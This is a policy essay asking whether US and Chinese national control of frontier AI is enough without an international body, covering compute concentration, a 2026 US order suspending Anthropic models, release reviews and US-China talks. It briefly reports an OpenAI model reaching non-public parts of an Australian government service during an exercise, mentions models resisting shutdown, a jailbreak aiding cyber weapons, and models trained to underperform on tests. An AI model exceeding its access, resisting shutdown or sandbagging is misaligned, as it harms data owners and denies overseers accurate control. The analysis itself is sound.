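# Whether National Control of Frontier AI in the United States and China Is Enough Without an International Body

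## The claim, the two host states and what a controller does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work, but people almost everywhere use the models and bear the risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists several risks that narrower AI systems do not carry: serious help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown.

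Some people conclude from this concentration that the world does not need an international authority above the American and Chinese governments if each controls the frontier developers on its own territory firmly enough. Only two governments would have to act, and both already have regulators, courts and police. A new international body would first need a treaty and the consent of the states it was meant to constrain.

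Two other views compete with this one. Some hold that the two states must also make an agreement with each other, without a body above them. Others want an international body, or at least a binding regime, with some authority over both. Under all three views, strong national control is necessary, and the dispute is about whether it is enough.

The United States and China are at present the two *host states*, where companies develop frontier AI. A *non-host state* has no frontier developer and has to deal with models made abroad by "companies it cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. The developer's location matters because training sets a model's capabilities, and every product that runs on the model inherits them. A government that can regulate the developer can act before a dangerous capability exists, while other governments mostly have to deal with models after their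 release.

### Safety as a control problem

The claim makes most sense if "control" is used as in safety engineering, where it has a fairly exact meaning. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a framework called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) summarises the framework and applies it to public-sector algorithms. Older approaches looked for the broken component or human error behind an accident. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, meaning that nothing kept the system out of a dangerous state when conditions turned bad. This can happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

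Suppose a government can order a company to hold back a new model. The government is the *controller*, and the process it controls is the company's development and release of models. The order is a *control action*. Test results, incident reports and inspections are *feedback*, the information the controller receives about the process. Officials use this feedback to form a *model of the process*, their working picture of what the AI can do, who already has access to it and how close it is to release. If that picture is out of date, they can give the wrong order even when their legal power is clear. Such an order is plausible, since Li (2026) reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* in July that the US and Chinese governments were tightening their control over frontier models, including the timing of releases.

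In Leveson's method for analysing such systems, a control action can go wrong in four ways. The government may fail to give a needed order. It may give an order that does harm, for instance by holding back a model that defenders need to repair their software. It may act at the wrong time, such as after someone has copied the model's parameters out of the company. Or it may lift an order too soon. The analyst then works backwards to the cause, which is often poor feedback or a mistaken understanding of the process.

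Feedback that looks complete on paper can still miss a lot. De Troya and colleagues took the public register entry for a Dutch city's welfare-eligibility software and asked eight people, including city staff, ombudsmen and civil society workers, to map the system around it. Their maps exposed hazards that the register alone could not have shown, such as citizens having no way to contest a wrong decision. The study was small and the system modest, but a regulator that knows a frontier developer mainly through the developer's own filings is in a similar position to someone who reads only the register.

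Controllers usually form a hierarchy. A legislature sets limits for a regulator, which sets limits for a company's management, which sets limits for the engineers who constrain the model. Each level also gets feedback from the one below. In both host states the national government is at the top, and no higher body can give it orders. The question is whether two separate hierarchies are enough, or whether they need a link between them or another level above both.

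STAMP does not by itself settle whether national control is enough without an international body. It does not require a single controller at the top, and an extra level adds delay and another model of the process that can be wrong. But having two controllers act on connected processes is a well-known cause of accidents, since each may assume that the other is handling a problem, or may undo what the other has done. The framework also fits chemical plants better than politics, because companies and governments have interests of their own. An AI company lobbies its regulator, and a government may badly want the technology it is supposed to restrain.

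### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "international AI governance" often run together arrangements that distribute control in quite different ways.

Under *separate national control*, each government regulates the developers on its territory and has no obligation to the other. Control is still separate if their rules are alike and their officials meet every month, because either government can change its rules at any time without breaking a promise.

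A *bilateral agreement* adds promises between the two states. They might agree to test models above a certain size before release, and to let each other check. This gives each government some information about the other's developers that it would otherwise have to get from spies and press reports, but it does not put anyone in charge of either government. A state that catches the other cheating can protest, retaliate or withdraw. Even if the agreement is legally binding and provides for inspectors, the two states still run it themselves.

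A *club* is a group of states that sets rules or shares benefits among its members and excludes others. In *The Compute Coalition* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose one for democracies. Members would speed up each other's investments in AI infrastructure, do joint research on safety and security, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. The club would deliberately exclude China, and part of its purpose would be to stay ahead of China. A club can therefore have dozens of members and still cover only one of the two host states, whereas a treaty between the United States and China would cover both.

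A *supranational body* has some authority over states. States must consent to join it, but it can later make decisions that bind members who disagree. Its authority may be narrow, so a body that could only send inspectors into a data centre over the government's objections would qualify. A yearly summit of all heads of state would not, because it has no authority over them.

These arrangements can coexist, and a supranational body would have to rely on national regulators for most of its work. The need for strong national control is therefore not an argument against such a body. The claim holds only if strong national control leaves nothing important for a higher level to do.

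### How concentrated frontier AI is

A figure of 90 percent often accompanies the claim. It has at least two possible origins, and they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined speed of large installations of AI chips) and China contained 15%, for a total of about 90%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's share at 14% and the European Union's below 5%.

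The other comes from three researchers at Oxford, Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. This is a share of facilities by operator, and the facilities themselves are more widely spread. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* puts the Oxford count of countries with specialised AI data centres at 32.

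State control over AI depends on both who operates a data centre and where it is. A data centre that Microsoft runs in Kenya counts as American in the Oxford figure, although it is on Kenyan soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government in Kenya's position can tax the operator, enforce rules on where data is kept and inspect the site more easily than it could inspect a foreign one. It does not automatically control the models companies train there. Authority over a single training run can therefore be split between the state where the chips are and the state where the company is based.

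Newer data put the two countries' combined share of AI compute (the computing power for training and running models) at about 82%, below the earlier figure of 90%. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips had gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two totals rest on different methods, so the difference is not evidence that compute is spreading to other countries. The American share may well be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the customs data by 何 (2026), puts it at 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. The same report gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of performance is much lower because it relies on weaker chips.

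Smuggling also makes China's true share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI's separate count of who owns the world's chips excludes smuggled ones. If the American officials who restrict these exports do not know the number smuggled to within a factor of five, they have poor feedback on their own control action.

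Ownership is also concentrated, which supports the claim because a regulator in Washington has few companies to oversee. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that companies' share of AI compute rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

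These figures all cover compute in general, most of which never trains a frontier model, so training runs are more relevant. They are usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a common threshold is 10^26 FLOP over the whole of training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, uses that number in its definition of a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk at a tenth of that, 10^25 FLOP.

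Schwab and colleagues applied California's threshold to twenty jurisdictions outside the two host states, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. According to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered in any of them had trained a general-purpose model with 10^26 or more operations by 30 July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are near the threshold but below it. The list does not cover every country, but it includes most of the plausible candidates.

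Sorting by headquarters makes the United Kingdom a non-host state only if one assigns Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London, to its American parent company. A fixed number of operations is a rough measure of capability, since better methods produce more capability per operation.

A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, also shows that the two states account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. It covers models in Epoch AI's database to August 2026 and divides the compute of multinational models among the countries involved. Model development is less concentrated below the frontier. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly index of AI, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The claim depends on concentration at the frontier,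 where it is greatest.

### The chips come from elsewhere

Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that governments can control compute more easily than algorithms or know-how, because it is physical and comes through a narrow supply chain. Much of that chain lies outside both host states. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands to print the circuits. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes largely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, also takes place in Taiwan for nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI could follow them through customs records.

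Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It also estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could be around 1% by 2028.

Calling the United States and China the two controllers of frontier AI is fair for development itself, but it overstates what they can do alone about the inputs to development. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean authorities can each interrupt the supply of something that frontier developers need, and American limits on chip exports work much better when they cooperate. These authorities can slow a developer down, but they have no way to test its newest model or halt a release.

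### The claim as an argument

The claim that two national controllers are enough can be written as four premises.

1. REACH: dangerous development happens where one of the two states can stop it.
2. STRENGTH: each state has the means to control it.
3. WILL: each state will use those means adequately.
4. COVERAGE: in doing so, the two will protect everyone else.

If all four hold, a further level of authority would add little. The concentration figures bear almost entirely on REACH, and they describe 2025 and 2026. But the premise has to stay true for as long as the danger lasts, even after developers in other countries can afford to reproduce a capability. It must also cover models that someone alters after release on a computer neither government knows about.

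STRENGTH covers every part of the control loop. A legal power to halt a release is of little use if the government has no staff who can judge the test results, or if the company has been using the model internally for months before it files a report.

The engineering picture helps least with WILL. A government can have excellent information and full legal authority and still let a risky model through because it fears that the other state will get there first. The premise also depends on who decides what counts as "adequately". A level of risk that seems acceptable to a state that gains most of the profit and military advantage may not seem acceptable to people in Nairobi or Jakarta.

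That is half of the problem with COVERAGE. A host state could protect its own population well and others badly. For example, it could warn its own banks and hospitals early about the software flaws a new model can find, and leave foreign ones to discover them later. Non-host states are writing their own rules, but they cannot regulate at the point where a model gets its capabilities.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. But they are linked, because a race between the two states could weaken both WILL and COVERAGE, and a determined government can usually build up its STRENGTH.

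Later sections test the premises. If any of them fails, that shows only that separate national control is not enough. Whether an agreement or an international body would do better may depend on which premise fails. For example, an agreement might ease a race, but no national or international authority can recall a model's parameters once thousands of people have downloaded them.

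## The case that two national controllers are enough

Few people defend all four premises at once. The officials and writers who come closest to this view have mostly argued for something narrower, and some would object to the strong national control it requires.

The White House rejects an international authority. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told delegates in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI policy must be local to fit the needs of particular people, that central bureaucracies slow adoption, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. Kratsios shared the claim's conclusion but did not defend STRENGTH or WILL, since he wanted rules for particular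 uses and sectors and did not promise that Washington would control frontier developers firmly.

The American position is somewhat flexible. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" in June 2026. He added that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not chosen an approach.

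Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the White House, made a more careful case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepted that AI might one day become so capable that it needs global oversight, but saw no current path to it. He thought the United States and China were in conflict over too much else, and he doubted that anyone could police worldwide limits without surveillance of every use of AI. He therefore wanted the United States to focus on domestic governance, designed so that other countries could adopt it later. Under his proposal, the government would license private bodies to certify developers who opt in, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Ball's argument is about what to do first, so he could be right even if domestic control turned out to be insufficient.

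Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries other than the United States and China cannot constrain American development. The European Union has tried hardest, with its AI Act, but he expects American companies to seek their own government's help whenever European enforcement becomes a real burden. He also sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its AI policy through the United Nations. He advises these countries to build up their defences against misuse and look after their own economic position.

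That claim is much weaker than the claim that two controllers are enough. Leicht thinks that misuse may do its earliest and most dramatic harm in countries without frontier developers, which is a reason to doubt COVERAGE. His argument also applies mainly to outside pressure, so it applies less to a body that both host states had chosen to join, though such a body is unlikely.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, expect authoritarian states to ignore any agreement and use American restraint to catch up. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which they think developers and governments are very unlikely to give. They favor American leadership in innovation instead. They also thought AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, so they had little reason to ask for strong controls at home. They wrote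 this in January 2025, well before the hacking abilities of new models alarmed Washington.

### The argument at its strongest

With the missing premises filled in, these positions combine into a better argument than any of their authors made alone.

Ball considers the frontier fairly legible to the law, even without a large expansion of the state, because only a few firms build frontier models. A frontier training run also needs a data centre with tens of thousands of chips and a grid connection large enough to power them, which its owner cannot hide from the local electricity company or from a government with satellites. The host government has police power over both the firm and the building, so it can demand records, send inspectors, fine the company, arrest its directors or cut off the electricity.

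An international body would have none of these powers on American or Chinese soil unless the host government lent them. Washington and Beijing can control their developers without such a body if they are willing to, and if either is unwilling, the body would have no police of its own to enforce controls there.

An international body could still do some damage by adding a second approval, and therefore more delay, to the national one. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's point that developers earn their best margins on a model in the few months before rivals match it, so each week of delay shortens the period in which they recover their investment. Ball was complaining about American restrictions, but waiting for international approval would have the same effect. The United States and China would also probably insist on vetoes, as they have on the UN Security Council, and each could then block any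 decision about its own companies. Inspectors would need to get close to the most valuable secrets in the industry, and some of them would come from, or report to, a rival.

The argument is strong on enforcement but weaker on motive, because it treats each government's willingness to hold back a dangerous model as fixed. A government might hold back if it knew the other was doing the same, and push ahead if it did not know. In that case an agreement or an international body could change what the two governments chose to do, even without the power to force them.

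### Eighteen days in June

The best demonstration of national power over frontier AI came on 12 June 2026. In a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone within hours, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts.

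The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious it was. Rozenshtein reports the government's side, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute.

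Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. According to the company, the government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says the demonstration it saw found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. There is too little public evidence to tell who was right.

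The Commerce Department relied on export-control law, which mostly governs what American companies send abroad. The law lets officials privately notify a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department had sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) knew of no precedent for using concerns about military intelligence to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

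It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export, as *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user only sends a prompt and receives an answer, without seeing the code or the *weights*, the numerical parameters that make up the model. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Its best reply is probably that a rival can extract some of the technology without seeing it by training its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay calls the legal backing novel and uncertain, and Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

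By the end of June, the government had either given way or got what it wanted. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence. The company had restored access worldwide by 1 July. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes this as a "fragile truce".

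Much of the disruption fell on foreign users. Anthropic described Fable as a model with hundreds of millions of users, and Kratsios had boasted in New Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people on leading American AI platforms log on from abroad. They lost the models without notice, and their own governments could not overrule the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but American law gave it no part in deciding whether to withdraw the model. In effect, the US government decided for the whole world, four months after its representative had rejected global governance.

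The order shows that a host state can cut off worldwide access to a model in one evening, provided the model runs on the servers of a company under its jurisdiction. An international body seems unlikely to act faster. REACH looks secure for models of this kind.

The order proves much less about STRENGTH. Its terms covered only foreigners, and it halted all use partly by accident, because Anthropic could not verify users' nationality. Otherwise, Americans would have kept both models, including any who wanted to exploit the jailbreak. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training a successor or letting its American staff use the models internally. It came after release, when any harm from the jailbreak could already have begun.

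The feedback was also poor. Anthropic, the American government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, yet the warning that led the government to act reportedly came from one of Anthropic's business partners. If Anthropic is right about GPT-5.5, officials stopped one model and left running another with the same relevant ability. Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order when the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. This matters for WILL because a government that uses its powers against companies it dislikes may leave a more cooperative company's dangerous model alone.

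### American control between emergencies

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a review of frontier models before release. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains the procedure. A classified benchmarking process determines which systems count as "covered frontier models". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days, cut from 90 in an earlier version, to assess a new model before the company's trusted partners receive it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order bars officials from turning the review into a compulsory licence. The benchmark measures hacking ability, as Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, so other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, do not bring a model into the review.

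After the Anthropic letter, developers had good reason to volunteer. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved the wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another export order had made the programme voluntary in name only. Ball reached a similar conclusion from a different political direction. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify for release.

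The rules are still not public. The White House finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite their September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. A restriction on sharing would directly affect COVERAGE, since foreign governments can hardly prepare for a model they are not allowed to see.

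There may be good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret, but they do not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the grounds for refusing a release. If these are secret, a developer cannot tell in advance what level of safety it has to reach, and the public cannot tell whether two companies with similar models were treated the same.

Staffing is another weakness. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 briefing on planned US-China talks, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can evaluate a frontier model often have no power to give orders and the agencies with that power often lack the skill to evaluate one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the American government's largest pool of expertise in testing frontier models, but its agreements with the leading developers are all voluntary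 and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

The clearest legal duties come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It gives California useful feedback but no power to halt a release. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that aims to pre-empt or penalise burdensome state AI laws, according to the law firm DWT (2025). The firm expected the states to fight it. The federal government may therefore weaken one of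 the few compulsory sources of information about its own frontier developers.

Congress could give the executive a firmer legal basis. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Another bill, which the House passed in January, would repair some of the legal weakness in the June order by extending export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Neither bill would by itself create a regulator that follows a model from training to release. Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both want the government to be able to stop unsafe models under a clear statutory process, and the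 Center would add court review.

### China's compulsory gate

China has the stronger law at the point of release, because it requires a check that American developers are only asked to undergo. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public must go through a filing and registration system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The Asia Society briefing calls this system the main clearance mechanism for such services. Developers of foundational language models must also carry out security assessments.

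However, the CAC's main job is to control online information, and much of its testing concerns what a chatbot says about politics and other sensitive subjects. A model could pass by refusing such questions and still be good at writing malware. The 2023 rules behind the system also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory could run a dangerous model internally for months without submitting it for testing.

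Chinese officials recognise the larger dangers. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which grades risks by severity and covers loss of control over AI and its misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But the framework is guidance, and no agency is responsible for testing frontier models against it and stopping those that fail.

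Responsibility for AI in China is spread across the state. The industry ministry handles technical standards and industrial policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, steers investment and has gained influence over AI companies that want to restructure abroad. The police and the intelligence service have their own cyber experts, and the armed forces follow commercial AI through a separate channel. The AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China at some international meetings, is a network of institutions and does not itself test models. The Asia Society briefing finds no sign that Chinese evaluators are as closely linked to security agencies or as deeply involved with developers as CAISI is.

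A general AI law could settle which Chinese agency is in charge. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023, but China still has no such law. This may matter less in China than it would elsewhere, because the party leadership can quickly resolve a dispute between agencies once it decides to, though someone still has to tell it that a particular model is dangerous.

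### An emergency brake or continuous control

STRENGTH requires some control at every stage at which a model could become dangerous. Neither country has that at present.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No federal permission needed; California requires a safety framework | No general licence needed |
| Use inside the company | California receives summaries of the company's own risk assessments | The 2023 rules for public services do not apply |
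| Public release | Voluntary federal review of up to 30 days, with the June order as a warning | Compulsory filing and security assessment |
| After release | Export-control letters on foreign access; incident reports to California | Regulators can order changes or suspend a service |

The United States can halt frontier AI in an emergency, and it is improvising a process, in private, for reviewing models at release. China has a formal release review, but built it mainly to check for something other than frontier AI risks. In both countries, control over the stages before release depends largely on what the developer chooses to do and disclose.

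The power to halt a model might be enough if frontier models became dangerous only after public release and if someone always noticed the danger in time. Recent experience casts doubt on this. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach involved OpenAI models, and TechRepublic describes it as a testing scare. A review of public releases comes too late if an accident happens during testing or a thief has already copied the weights.

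Still, the gaps in what the two governments have built so far do not show that national control must fail. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, and by July the American government was deciding when leading models could go on sale. A government that can move that fast could also hire evaluators, publish its criteria and put inspectors inside the laboratories. An international body would need the same scarce evaluators and would probably take longer to recruit them. On STRENGTH, then, defenders of the view can fairly say that weak national control should be fixed by improving it, though whether the two governments will want to do so is a separate question.

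### The precedent of large aircraft

Anthropic has proposed a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to screen advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Aviation is also the best precedent for the claim that a few national controllers can protect everybody. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. The FAA certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency certifies Airbus's. Most other countries accept these certificates after a limited review of their own. A passenger in Nairobi therefore relies on American and European regulators, and flying is extremely safe.

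However, the two regulators operate under minimum airworthiness standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet those standards. The acceptance that makes the precedent attractive therefore depends partly on a treaty. Still, ICAO's authority is modest. It audits how well states oversee aviation, but it has no inspectors in Boeing's factories and cannot ground an aircraft.

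The Boeing 737 MAX showed what can happen when the main controller makes a mistake. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries later found that the FAA had not known enough about how the software worked, which in Leveson's terms means that the controller had a wrong model of the process.

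China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union did so on 12 March. The FAA still saw no basis for grounding it that day, but followed on 13 March. Other states made the difference, rather than ICAO, because each could act on its own judgement and keep the aircraft out of its airspace. The episode counts against relying on the manufacturer's home government alone, but gives little support to a powerful central body. It favours minimum international rules together with many regulators that can refuse an aircraft.

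Non-host states have less power to refuse AI. A government can block a foreign chatbot within its borders, but an attacker elsewhere can still use the same model against its hospitals. Regulators acted in 2019 after a new aircraft crashed twice within five months. A government would lack such clear evidence against an AI model, because the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

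The American and European regulators also had decades of cooperation behind them, and their governments were allies. The pair that matters for AI is the United States and China, and aviation is a less encouraging example when the certificate is Chinese. China certified its own large airliner, the C919, in 2022, and European regulators were still examining it three years later.

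## The case for an agreement between the two states and no body above them

Supporters of a purely bilateral approach to frontier AI accept that separate national control leaves a gap, because two controllers acting on connected processes can misread or undo each other's actions. They think a direct link between Washington and Beijing can close that gap, even without the trust between allies that let American and European aviation regulators rely on each other's work.

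During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. Better American regulation might have prevented the accident, but after it happened, American officials would have had to explain it to Beijing quickly.

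An agreement between the United States and China does not require an international secretariat. An office that collects every state's reports and passes them on would save a lot of work among twenty states, which form 190 pairs. Between two states, it would mostly add delay and more people who could leak secrets. Two states can also bargain faster than twenty, and each can answer the other's cheating by dropping its own restraint.

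### Three degrees of coordination

The two governments could coordinate loosely or closely, and closer coordination would require each to reveal more.

The loosest form of agreement is *parallel rules based on shared evidence*. The two governments tell each other what they have learned, such as how criminals used a model to break into a water utility, and each then writes its own rules. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favour roughly this in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want a modest exchange of technical practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures that requires no negotiation. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising place to start, with cyberattacks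 and biological misuse first.

Shared evidence can be enough when a government would want to act regardless of what the other does. Neither government wants terrorists to build a pathogen, so each has a reason to tighten its own rules once it learns that a model could help terrorists do so.

*Common tests with private results* would go further. The two governments might agree on a simulated company network for models to attack, and on a score above which a developer must add safeguards before release. Each government would test its own developers' models and keep the scores private. Each would then know what standard the other had promised to apply, but not how capable the other's models were.

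But neither state could tell whether the other had run the tests or acted on the results. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a test it knew was coming. Some tests are dangerous to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to contain some of the knowledge needed to make one. The American benchmark for hacking ability is classified, so Washington would have to disclose part of it or build another for joint use.

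With *verified limits*, each state would promise not to do something it might otherwise do, and let the other check. It might agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to let AI systems develop their successors without human approval. Only verified limits address the case where each government would hold back if it knew the other was doing the same. They are also the hardest to agree on. "Both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe," Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but she thinks aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition.

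### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks go back to President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An earlier attempt, a 2024 meeting in Geneva, stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from it that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

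Both sides had reasons to talk. Before the September summit in Washington, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Singer thought both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

At the end of that summit, the two governments published almost identical commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the Chinese had agreed to use it too, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text still uses "AI". This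 difference is harmless, but it is a reason not to treat one government's description of a deal as evidence that the other agreed to it.

Other reported outcomes come from one side only. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list this.

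Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump, by contrast, warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Euronews ran the headline *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Yet he also told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A president can consistently reject a global regulator and still want a few understandings with Beijing.

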